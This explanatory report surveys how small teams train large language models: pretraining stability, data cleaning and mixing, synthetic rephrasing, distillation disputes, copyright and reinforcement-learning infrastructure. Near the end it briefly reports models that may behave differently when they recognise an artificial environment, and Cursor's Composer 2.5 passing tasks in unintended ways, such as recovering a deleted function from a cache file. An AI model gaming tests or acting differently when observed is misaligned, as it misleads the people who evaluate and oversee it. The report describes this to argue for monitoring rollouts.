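Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as they run, deliberately starts training early and changes the recipe when problems appear. Its 32-billion-parameter model reused most of the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model. It trained as expected for about 70,000 steps, apart from frequent spikes in the loss. The team limited the size of parameter updates and skipped unusually large ones, but could no longer prevent serious spikes by step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens. Rebuilding the optimizer's saved averages helped for only a few thousand steps. Switching to a different optimizer, Muon, also failed, though the team did not fully retune it.

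The team then added QK-Norm, which normalizes the numbers that attention compares, and resumed training from its weights at step 80,000. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens and never spiked again. Several other fixes had already failed from the same point, so this is much better evidence about the cause than Arcee's rescue.

Marin concluded that it should have tested QK-Norm earlier, and said that its experience with the 8-billion-parameter model had made it overconfident. But it had also done a trial run with 70 billion parameters, which was stable without QK-Norm. The 32-billion-parameter model became severely unstable only after trillions of tokens, so even a test on a large model can miss an instability if it ends too soon.

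In the last phase, Marin discovered that its mathematics data contained test questions and that its shuffling method grouped similar texts together. It threw away 1.07 trillion tokens of training and repeated the phase with cleaner data and better shuffling. The model's score on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, rose from 29% to 43%.

Changing a recipe during a run makes sense when the new version can reuse most of the old weights and the team has kept a good checkpoint to return to. Adding QK-Norm met both conditions. A new tokenizer would be much harder to introduce mid-run because the model would have to relearn what its tokens mean, so a team should settle such choices before training starts.

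### When systematic testing is worth it

Suppose the largest of three test models uses 1% of the compute of the full-scale run, and all three together use about 1.1%. Testing 100 ideas then takes slightly more compute than the run itself. If 30 ideas pass and each saves 5%, the combined gain is 2.7 to 4.3 times, depending on how much they overlap. That would save more compute than the tests used, even if the team trained only one large model, and a team that trains several can reuse the improvements.

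Time is often the bigger obstacle. Working through 100 ideas takes months, and a startup with a rented cluster or little money left may not have that long. Such a team can rely on experience instead, as Reka did. This can work when the new model closely resembles ones the team has trained before, but experience helps much less with a design nobody on the team has used. A team in a hurry can copy most of a published recipe and save its few tests for the parts it changes. It can give the test models the same share of active experts as the final model and train at least one of them for much longer than the rest.

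## Assembling the training data

Teams can use small test runs to compare sources of text as well as network designs, but they first need clean text to test. Microsoft AI prepared all the data for MAI-Thinking-1 itself and published page counts for most of the steps. Few small teams could repeat that work, and they rarely need to, because other organisations give away or sell the results of almost every step.

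### From web pages to clean text

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages. Microsoft AI's crawler saved about 1.2 trillion pages. Small teams usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, or from an open corpus built from it, such as Hugging Face's FineWeb or NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC.

Text extraction turns each web page's HTML into plain text and drops the menus and footers. The free program Trafilatura handles ordinary articles well but often loses equations and code. For science pages, Microsoft AI went back to the original HTML, split it into sections and had a language model mark each one "keep" or "remove". The model couldn't add any words, so this step introduced no AI-written text. PDFs need more work. Microsoft AI narrowed 10 billion PDFs to 620 million before running text recognition, and ended up with about 3.65 trillion tokens.

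Filtering removes spam, adult material and badly written pages. A common method is to have a large model rate a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to predict those ratings for the rest. FineWeb's classifier scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on different data and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on pages rated 4 or 5 gave an average of 11.8, compared with 8.8 for pages rated 0 or 1. But training on DCLM, another open corpus, gave 13.8, so a strict filter doesn't make up for choosing a worse corpus. A team that collects its own pages can use NVIDIA's published filtering code, which includes several ready-made classifiers.

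The next step is to remove duplicates, which waste compute and encourage the model to memorise. Exact copies are easy to find because they produce the same digital fingerprint. Near-copies are harder. Comparing every pair among 423 billion pages would take about 9 × 10²² comparisons, so teams use a shortcut called MinHash:

1. Cut each document into short overlapping pieces and give every distinct piece a random number.
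2. Record the lowest number in each document. Two documents record the same one with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity J, because the lowest-numbered piece in the pair is equally likely to be any of their distinct pieces, and the records match only if both documents contain it.
3. Repeat with many sets of random numbers, arranged in b groups of r. Treat two documents as likely copies if all the numbers in at least one group match.

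The chance of catching a pair is then:

P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 20 groups of 13, for example, the method catches 99.7% of pairs with a similarity of 0.9, 68% of those at 0.8 and 0.2% of those at 0.5. Sorting the groups brings matching documents together, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair. Microsoft AI set its threshold at 0.8. It also looked for documents with the same content in different words, such as thousands of students' solutions to one programming exercise, and kept only a few from each cluster.

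| Step | Pages left from Microsoft AI's own crawl |
|---|---|
| Collection and text extraction | 1.2 trillion |
| Removal of prohibited and adult pages | 794 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 423 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 190 billion, of which 73 billion in English |
| Quality filters for general English pages | 4.6 billion |

A team that uses an open corpus can skip most of the work in this table. Marin took 97% of its main pretraining mix from Nemotron-CC, 2.3% from an open code collection and 0.5% from a mathematical one. Its 32-billion-parameter base model averaged 65.2 on 19 benchmarks, slightly ahead of Ai2's OLMo 2 at 63.2 and behind Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 at 68.1. On the hardest mathematics test it scored only 15, against Qwen's 36. Open web text seems to be good enough for a respectable general model, but a team that wants a model strong in mathematics or code has to find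 more data of that kind.

Borrowed data can also have hidden faults. The test questions that spoiled Marin's first attempt at its last training phase came from someone else's collection of mathematics data. Marin had already changed its code to remove the questions, but the cluster still held an older copy of the data that included them.

The other option is to hire a specialist, as Arcee did with DatologyAI. According to *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (Morcos, 2026), the company cleans a client's public, licensed or private text, selects the most useful parts, rewrites them in new forms, and decides how to mix and order the result. Morcos, who runs DatologyAI, admits that firms like it have a commercial reason not to publish their best methods. A client may therefore get the data without learning how to make more.

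### How Microsoft AI chose its mixture

A team then has to decide how much of each source the model should see. Microsoft AI tried to predict the best mixture from small models. It varied the shares of the sources, trained a small model on each mixture and scored it on the weighted set of private tests described earlier. It could then use the results to fit a formula that predicts a mixture's score from its shares, and search for the mixture with the best predicted score. It trained several thousand models this way, with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters each. One published example uses 183 models, trained on 61 mixtures at three sizes, to show the trade-off between predicting code well and predicting web pages well.

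The method assumes that the better mixture at small scale is also better at large scale. Microsoft AI found an exception in an earlier generation of models. It compared a mixture that was about half code with one that had much more science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) text. In small runs, the STEM-heavy mixture did better on unseen STEM text, as expected. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The STEM-heavy model led on the STEM test at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training.

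Two sources of good STEM text, both with many near-copies and little variety, may explain the reversal. They made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other, or roughly 2.4 trillion tokens compared with 60 billion. A small model could keep learning from them, while a large one probably learned what it could and then saw the same material repeatedly. Microsoft AI presents this as a hypothesis, and the two mixtures also differed in other ways.

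By the 6 · N · D estimate, each of those two large runs took 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as Trinity Large's pretraining. A small team can't afford runs that large, but it can copy a cheaper safeguard from Microsoft AI. When the company tests a source on a small model, it shrinks the source so that the test repeats it as often as the full-scale run would. Its final run went through 300 billion tokens of mathematics more than five times, so a test with 1% as many training tokens should draw on only 3 billion tokens of mathematics. With all 300 billion available, the test would use only 16 billion and might not repeat any text, which would make the source look better than it is.

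For the final mixture, Microsoft AI sorted its data into about ten categories. It alternated between adjusting the shares of datasets within each category and the shares of whole categories, and let no dataset repeat more than eight times. It then retrained models on the best few mixtures with 2.8 times the compute, and this time the same mixture still performed best.

| Source | Distinct tokens, trillions | Tokens used in training, trillions | Share of training | Average passes |
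|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 54.6% | 2.2 |
| STEM | 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.8% | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.4% | 5.3 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.7 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 0.5 |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 14.9% | 0.6 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

General web text makes up only 15% of the total. *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026) puts the figure at roughly 85% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee, thinks the share has changed because developers now want a base model to be a good starting point for reinforcement learning on code and reasoning.

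### Putting the data in order

Teams usually change the mix as training goes on. In mid-training, Microsoft AI raised STEM and mathematics to 35% of the mix, kept code at 55% and left 10% for everything else. Within each phase, the training program needs to shuffle the data so that every batch resembles that phase's overall mix.

Marin's original shuffle, the one that grouped similar texts together, chose which item to read at position x with this formula:

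p(x) = (a · x + b) mod N

Marin first shuffled its training data with a formula that reaches every item exactly once and needs almost no memory. But if the formula moves through the dataset in short, regular steps, neighbouring items, which often come from the same source, end up in the same stretch of training. Marin replaced it with a Feistel network, a technique from cryptography that scrambles the digits of each item's position number several times and still reaches every item once. The model's prediction error on unseen text fell across the board, though Marin changed the mathematics data at the same time.

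### Rewriting text with a model

A team that runs short of good text can have a model rewrite what it has. In this method, called synthetic rephrasing, the model receives a document and an instruction such as "turn this into a list of questions and answers". Morcos shows a report on a corporate takeover rewritten as true-or-false questions, one of hundreds of templates that DatologyAI uses. A small model can write useful training text for a much larger one because it only has to restate the facts in the document accurately. If a model writes a textbook from memory instead, mistakes and gaps in its knowledge limit the result.

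In the most useful public tests of rephrasing, Niklaus and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. Half of the tokens came from top-rated FineWeb pages and half from rewritten versions of such pages.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top-rated FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM pages only | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
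| Half rewritten as frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.3 |

Every version beat the original pages alone, but plain paraphrasing did not beat DCLM. The form of the rewriting mattered more than the size of the model that did it. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters scored 15.3 and one with 27 billion scored 14.8, a gap close to the random variation between runs. This suggests that the larger model isn't worth the extra cost.

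Variety in model-written training text also mattered more than how closely the text followed instructions. Models learned more from text by Hugging Face's SmolLM2 than from text by Alibaba's Qwen 3, even though SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions to only 68% of its mathematics problems and Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time. Qwen 3 started 115 of 1,000 samples with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

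Rewritten text works best when mixed with ordinary pages. With tutorials alone, the score fell from 14.3 to 12.3. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare natural, synthetic and mixed data. Niklaus and colleagues cite their results as further evidence that a mixture is better. Some of the gain from rewritten text may come from practice with the test format. It helped most with finding answers in a passage and made models slightly worse at two tests of everyday common sense.

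The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, is free to download and contains 486 billion tokens. Producing it took about 14,700 GPU-hours, or six days on 100 H100 chips.

### Trinity Large's synthetic text

Arcee used rephrasing on a much larger scale. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, DatologyAI produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, plus 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. These roughly 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into a mix of 20 trillion, and Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens sampled from that mix. If the sample had the same proportions as the mix, it included about 7 trillion synthetic tokens. DatologyAI gives different totals in different places. One of its case studies lists over 8 trillion synthetic tokens and 12 trillion from the web, while its *Eating the Rainbow* lists more than 10 trillion synthetic and 10 trillion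 web tokens.

The company made the text on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100 chips. It hasn't published the total GPU-hours, but other projects give a range. At FinePhrase's speed, 8.3 trillion tokens would take 250,000 GPU-hours, or about five days on 2,048 chips. REWIRE, an earlier dataset made with a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 30 times as long per token. At that speed, the same work would take about five months. DatologyAI found little benefit from using models above 3 billion parameters to rewrite text, so the actual total is probably closer to the lower estimate.

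There is good evidence that DatologyAI's method works, but none that isolates its effect on Trinity Large. The best controlled test is in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), which describes BeyondWeb, the method that the Trinity data built on. DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. Models trained on 40% BeyondWeb text and 60% ordinary web text averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 61.1% when the synthetic part came from Nemotron-CC and 56.6% with web text alone. The BeyondWeb model needed only 23 billion tokens to match the web-only model's final score. But DatologyAI sells this method, and some of the gain comes from better selection, because it rewrote carefully selected pages while the ordinary web text had little filtering.

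The evidence for Trinity Large covers the whole recipe, so it doesn't separate the effect of rephrasing from that of filtering, mixing or the architecture. The base model scored about as well as Z.ai's GLM 4.5 Base, with roughly 40% as many active parameters. Morcos also reports that a trend line through two small models trained on DatologyAI's data passes close to the result for Trinity Large, which used about 50 times their compute. This suggests that a team can test a data recipe on small models before a large run. Rephrasing probably helped Trinity Large, but nobody has published a comparison that would show how much.

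Microsoft AI got good results with no synthetic pretraining text, so rephrasing isn't essential. But it could start from 1.2 trillion pages and pay for books and journals. A team that can do neither would benefit more from rephrasing the good text it can get.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In its fullest form, the model being trained learns to match the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next token. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate and widely used. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so they would have to train on its answers, worked solutions or recorded attempts at longer tasks.

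Training a new model to imitate a teacher's solutions before reinforcement learning can make post-training much shorter. Suppose the new model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning then has to generate about 1,000 attempts to find one success to learn from. If imitation first raises the success rate to one in five, reinforcement learning needs about five attempts for each success.

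*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, concludes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Microsoft AI argues that skills learned through distillation are quicker to acquire but less robust and harder to steer than skills learned without it. It presents this as a design principle, without an experiment comparing the two.

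All this makes it hard to say which models a team developed independently. Arcee spent most of its cluster time on pretraining and kept post-training short, partly by using instructions that unnamed "stronger teacher models" had written. Morcos says the project used no closed models, so the teachers were presumably open-weight. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Even Microsoft AI, which kept other models' writing out of its training text, used Alibaba's Qwen models to help select that text by finding similar documents and grading web pages about programming. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "built from scratch" unless the developer says which kinds of help it ruled out.

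### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had been illegally distilling its models over the past year. DeepSeek had not publicly responded when CNN reported on the memo in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and said the companies had broken its terms of service. They allegedly also used services that resell access to Claude.

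Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives the alleged totals as more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Ai2's Tülu 3 used roughly a million prompts for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's total is only about 15% of that, which seems too small to explain much of its success, though some of the exchanges reportedly targeted valuable material such as step-by-step reasoning. MiniMax's total could have supplied a large part of a post-training dataset, but a single long coding task can involve many exchanges, and Anthropic's counts don't show how much any model improved. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the episode to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

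In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of running the largest distillation campaign it had found. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* covered the story. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

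Governments then took up the dispute. US officials raised it with Chinese regulators in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly warned that sanctions were possible. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

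Anthropic has since attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither list measures how common the practice is in China. The Reuters investigation is better evidence of that, though it doesn't confirm any particular accusation. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from university research into ordinary industrial use.

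At least one large Chinese developer reportedly decided against distilling rivals' models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from doing so and accepted that progress would be slower.

None of the accused companies is a small team as this report uses the term, but small teams build on their models. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, a company that trains on Kimi's outputs may be learning indirectly from Claude without breaking Anthropic's terms itself.

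### Copyright and licences

Web pages, books and code usually belong to someone, and even if a corpus is free to download, not every author in it has necessarily agreed to the use of their work. Microsoft AI's crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner says what crawlers may collect. The company also excludes known piracy sites, and it licenses books and journals from publishers. It won't publish its full list of sources, partly for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check how well these measures work.

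Small teams can rarely afford many data licences. Morcos says all of Trinity Large's data came from public datasets, and Mirendil also used only public data. Using public data saves money and negotiation, but the team inherits whatever legal risk the original collectors took. Rewriting the text may not remove that risk. Copyright generally doesn't protect facts, but it can protect the way an author expressed them, and a close paraphrase may keep much of that expression.

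A team can take some precautions with little effort, such as applying public blocklists, as Microsoft AI did for piracy and adult sites, and choosing code collections limited to permissive licences. Marin goes further by publishing the name and share of every dataset it uses, so authors can at least find out whether their work might be included.

Synthetic text is also subject to the terms of the model that generated it. Most leading closed-model companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. A team can avoid this restriction by rewriting its text with an open-weight model whose licence allows training on its outputs. Small models rewrite text well, so the team loses little quality by using one.

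## Inference software and reinforcement learning

A team needs fast inference software, the code that runs a trained model, long before it has any customers. The team uses it to rewrite text for pretraining and to run every evaluation in which the model writes answers. Reinforcement learning usually needs the most inference, because the model has to make many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, before it can learn from them. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 GPUs (84%) only generated rollouts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, with up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for training.

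Generation takes so many GPUs because a model writes one token at a time. A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text together during training, but during generation it has to read the model's active parameters from memory again for each new token. Inference software works on many rollouts at once so that they can share each read. It also stores intermediate results for the earlier text, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time it uses a tool.

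Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, thinks most teams use too many GPUs for inference. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he argues that a training update takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating the same tokens, so a team should need only a third as many GPUs for inference as for training. Microsoft AI used more than five times as many for inference as for training. Cassano blames poorly optimised open software, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft AI generates many rollouts that it never trains on, and Reflection's system has to reprocess long conversations whenever the model's weights change.

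### One reinforcement learning step

Each step starts with tasks that a program can check. For its software tasks, Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub and narrowed them to about 4.87 million that had a linked problem report. An AI agent then tried to build a working copy of each project. The company kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human developer's fix and passed after it. The model gets the problem description but not the tests.

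The inference machines then generate a group of rollouts, or attempts, for each task. The model learns little from comparing attempts when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, so Microsoft AI makes 16 attempts first and continues only if between 1 and 12 of them succeed. It then generates a full group of 128 and trains on it if 10% to 80% succeed.

A scoring program gives each rollout a reward R, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training code compares this with the rest of the group to get the rollout's advantage, A:

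A = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 32 of 128 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The training code then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage.

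Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Suppose every attempt at a task is correct, but half score 1.00 and half score 0.99 because they took slightly longer. Dividing would give them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half had failed, so the model would learn as much from a trivial difference in length as from a difference in correctness.

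Finally, the training machines send the new weights to the inference machines. A copy of Cursor's trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, and a training step lasts only 5 to 15 minutes. Because each step changes the weights very little, Cursor sends only the differences, which compress to a few gigabytes. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, even to a cluster on another continent.

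### Waiting for the slowest rollout

The simplest way to run this loop is to wait for every rollout to finish, update the weights and start again. Suppose that 100 GPUs generate ten rollouts each, at 50 tokens per second per rollout. Of the 1,000 rollouts, 990 are 15,000 tokens long and take 5 minutes. The other ten are 120,000 tokens long, take 40 minutes, and happen to run on ten different GPUs. After 5 minutes, 90 GPUs have nothing left to do:

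GPU time in use = (90 × 5 + 10 × 40) ÷ (100 × 40) = 850 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 21%

So 1% of the rollouts leave all but ten of the GPUs idle for 79% of the time, and each of those ten runs one rollout instead of ten. The training machines also wait for the full 40 minutes. Such long rollouts are common in practice. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), for example, describes training a model to use desktop software, where an attempt could take more than 40 minutes.

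In asynchronous training, a GPU starts a new rollout as soon as one finishes, and the training machines use completed rollouts as they arrive. The average rollout in the example takes 5.35 minutes, so the same GPUs could produce 1,000 rollouts every 5.35 minutes instead of every 40, about 7.5 times as many. The training machines would have to process rollouts at that rate too.

The drawback is that rollouts go stale, because the training code may update the model several times before a long rollout finishes. The rollout then shows what an older version would do. The longest rollouts, which usually come from the hardest problems, become the most out of date. Microsoft AI discards any rollout generated with weights more than eight updates behind. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the successor to Upstage's Solar Open, describes a more forgiving rule based on the share of fresh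 tokens, which avoids wasting a long rollout's compute over a few stale tokens.

Cursor and Reflection AI reduce staleness by updating the weights in the middle of a rollout, so later tokens come from a newer model. Reflection found that the largest part of the remaining staleness came from differences between rollouts in the same group, since some progressed much faster than others. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran Cursor's inference, estimates that asynchronous training may lose a few percent in learning efficiency, while synchronous training leaves about half the hardware idle. This tradeoff clearly favors asynchronous training for long tasks.

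### When two programs disagree about a token

Teams generally use one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them, because the two jobs need different optimisations. Even with identical weights, the programs can assign different probabilities to the same token. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 rounds to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) rounds to 101. Inference software may also use less precise numbers to save time.

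Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences between the inference and training software. A tiny difference can make the router choose a different expert, which changes the output much more than the rounding alone would. The training program may then adjust an expert that had no part in generating the token.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this problem from ordinary staleness by writing the total change in a token's probability as a product:

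π_train,new ÷ π_infer,old = (π_train,new ÷ π_train,old) × (π_train,old ÷ π_infer,old)

Each π is the probability that one program assigns to the token, using either the new weights or the old ones that generated it. The first factor on the right measures how much the model has changed since it generated the token. Teams usually clip this factor, which means ignoring changes beyond a set range. Microsoft AI's range runs from 0.4 to 2.5, and its software can raise the upper limit to 5 if the model's outputs become too uniform. The second factor, often written π_train/π_infer, is the mismatch, which would always be 1 if the programs agreed.

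Multiplying a token's effect on training by π_train/π_infer corrects for the mismatch, because a token that the inference program picks twice as often as it should then counts half as much. But the ratio can become enormous when the inference program gives a token a very low probability. Truncated importance sampling therefore limits it to:

min(π_train/π_infer, C)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 2 as a typical value of C. If the training program assigns a token a probability of 0.30 and the inference program assigns 0.25, the token gets a weight of 1.2. If the inference program instead assigns 0.01, the ratio is 30, and the method caps the weight at 2. A stricter version ignores tokens whose ratio exceeds C.

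In principle, the exact correction uses the product of the ratios across the whole rollout. Suppose each token's log-ratio is randomly about +0.01 or −0.01. Over 10,000 tokens, the sum would typically have a magnitude of about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, so the product would be about 2.7 or 1/2.7. Correcting each token separately introduces some bias but varies much less.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the training and inference programs assigned tokens probabilities that differed little on average, but the largest difference could reach 1.0. In that case, one program gave a token a probability of nearly 1 and the other gave it nearly 0.

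Mismatches between inference and training software can severely damage training. When Cursor used a fast approximation for converting numbers to a 4-bit format, training diverged after roughly 100 steps, though the same approximation caused no trouble with an 8-bit format. A Microsoft AI run diverged within a few steps because its inference software chose only among the most likely tokens, which together made up 97% of the probability, while the training program still counted the rest. Smaller mismatches may just slow learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removed the mismatch completely in an experiment on school mathematics problems, and the model learned faster and earned higher rewards.

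Making both programs add numbers in the same order can remove nearly all of the mismatch, but Dzhulgakov says this can make the system two or three times slower. He and Cursor accepted a slowdown of a few percent to remove about 90% of the mismatch. Router replay is a fix that takes less compute. The inference program records which experts it used, and the training program uses the same ones. Cursor, Microsoft AI and Reflection AI do this. Microsoft AI uses 16-bit numbers in both programs, while Cursor generates with 4-bit numbers for speed and makes the training program's forward pass match.

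Returning to an earlier checkpoint often doesn't rescue a run that has collapsed, because the fault may have entered the weights many steps earlier. Microsoft AI instead collected about a million successful solutions from the failed run, trained a clean copy of the model to imitate them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. It had to do this less often as its software improved.

### What teams adopt, build and rent

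Even well-funded companies use the open inference programs vLLM and SGLang. Teams vary more in what they use to coordinate rollouts, scoring and training in reinforcement learning.

| Project | Inference | Reinforcement learning framework |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | SGLang | Built its own, Rocket |
| Reflection AI, Beam | SGLang | Built its own |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | Rented from Fireworks | Built its own |
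| *MintAct* | SGLang | Adopted verl and rLLM |
| *Li²SAO* | SGLang | Modified Slime |

The last two are research projects. *MintAct* (2026) describes a model that operates websites and apps, and *Li²SAO* (2026) tests a training method partly on software repair. Both teams built asynchronous systems from free parts, so a small team can start this way. The Li²SAO team had to change Slime because it cut off unfinished answers whenever new weights arrived.

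Open frameworks can become a constraint at larger scale. Microsoft AI wrote its own framework, Rocket, because the open ones it considered could not support asynchronous training across several thousand GPUs. Prime Intellect, which managed Arcee's clusters, has an open framework called prime-rl. *WeightBridge* (2026) argues that prime-rl's direct method of sending weights slows down as the number of inference copies grows, because all the copies draw on a single source. But *WeightBridge* presents a competing library, and a team with a few dozen GPUs may never run into this slowdown.

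Reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining in one respect, because the inference GPUs don't all have to work in lockstep. If one fails, another can take over its rollouts while the rest continue. They don't need to be in the same place either. Cursor used four clusters in different parts of the world. When customer demand was lowest, it also borrowed GPUs that served its previous model. A small team that can't rent one very large cluster could generate most of its rollouts on several small ones.

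### Cursor's Composer

Cursor built Composer 2 from an existing open-weight model instead of pretraining one from scratch. It tested several and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor then continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of mostly code, and used reinforcement learning on the kinds of jobs its customers do.

Before committing to the extra pretraining, Cursor tested whether it would help. It trained a smaller Qwen model on three amounts of code and gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards. This is consistent with Magic's test on mathematics.

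Cursor ran reinforcement learning in an environment that closely copied its product. Cassano says models can sometimes recognise an artificial environment and behave differently in it. Cursor therefore ran the tasks in full virtual machines, with the same tools its customers' agents use. Each of its clusters can start more than 500 of these machines per second.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
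|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 improved by far the most on Cursor's private benchmark, where it came close to the 63.9 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it barely beat the score that Moonshot reports for the original model. This is strong evidence that further training can fit an open model to a particular product, but weaker evidence that it improves the model's programming in general.

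Because Cursor started from Kimi, it didn't have to design an architecture, collect trillions of tokens of general text or run a full pretraining job. Cassano says starting with pretraining would have taken a very long time to produce something customers could use. Cursor also chose not to build its own inference software because it wanted its limited number of engineers to work on training.

But this approach took a lot of compute. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi model, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's share at 85%, nearly six times the rest. A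 startup without Cursor's tens of thousands of GPUs would have to do much less training or start with a smaller model.

Composer 2.5 also needed harder tasks, because it began to solve most of the existing ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For some of these, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to restore it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model sometimes completed tasks in unintended ways. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. That would pass the tests, so teams need to read rollouts or monitor them automatically, as well as score them.

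Cursor came to depend on Moonshot for its base model, Kimi, and on Fireworks for inference and, through a partnership, the right to use Kimi commercially. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 and confirmed the connection only after users found references to it. The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) that co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and noted that relying on a Chinese model could raise political concerns in the United States. Moonshot can't take back weights that Cursor has already downloaded, but it could keep its next model closed or change the licence.

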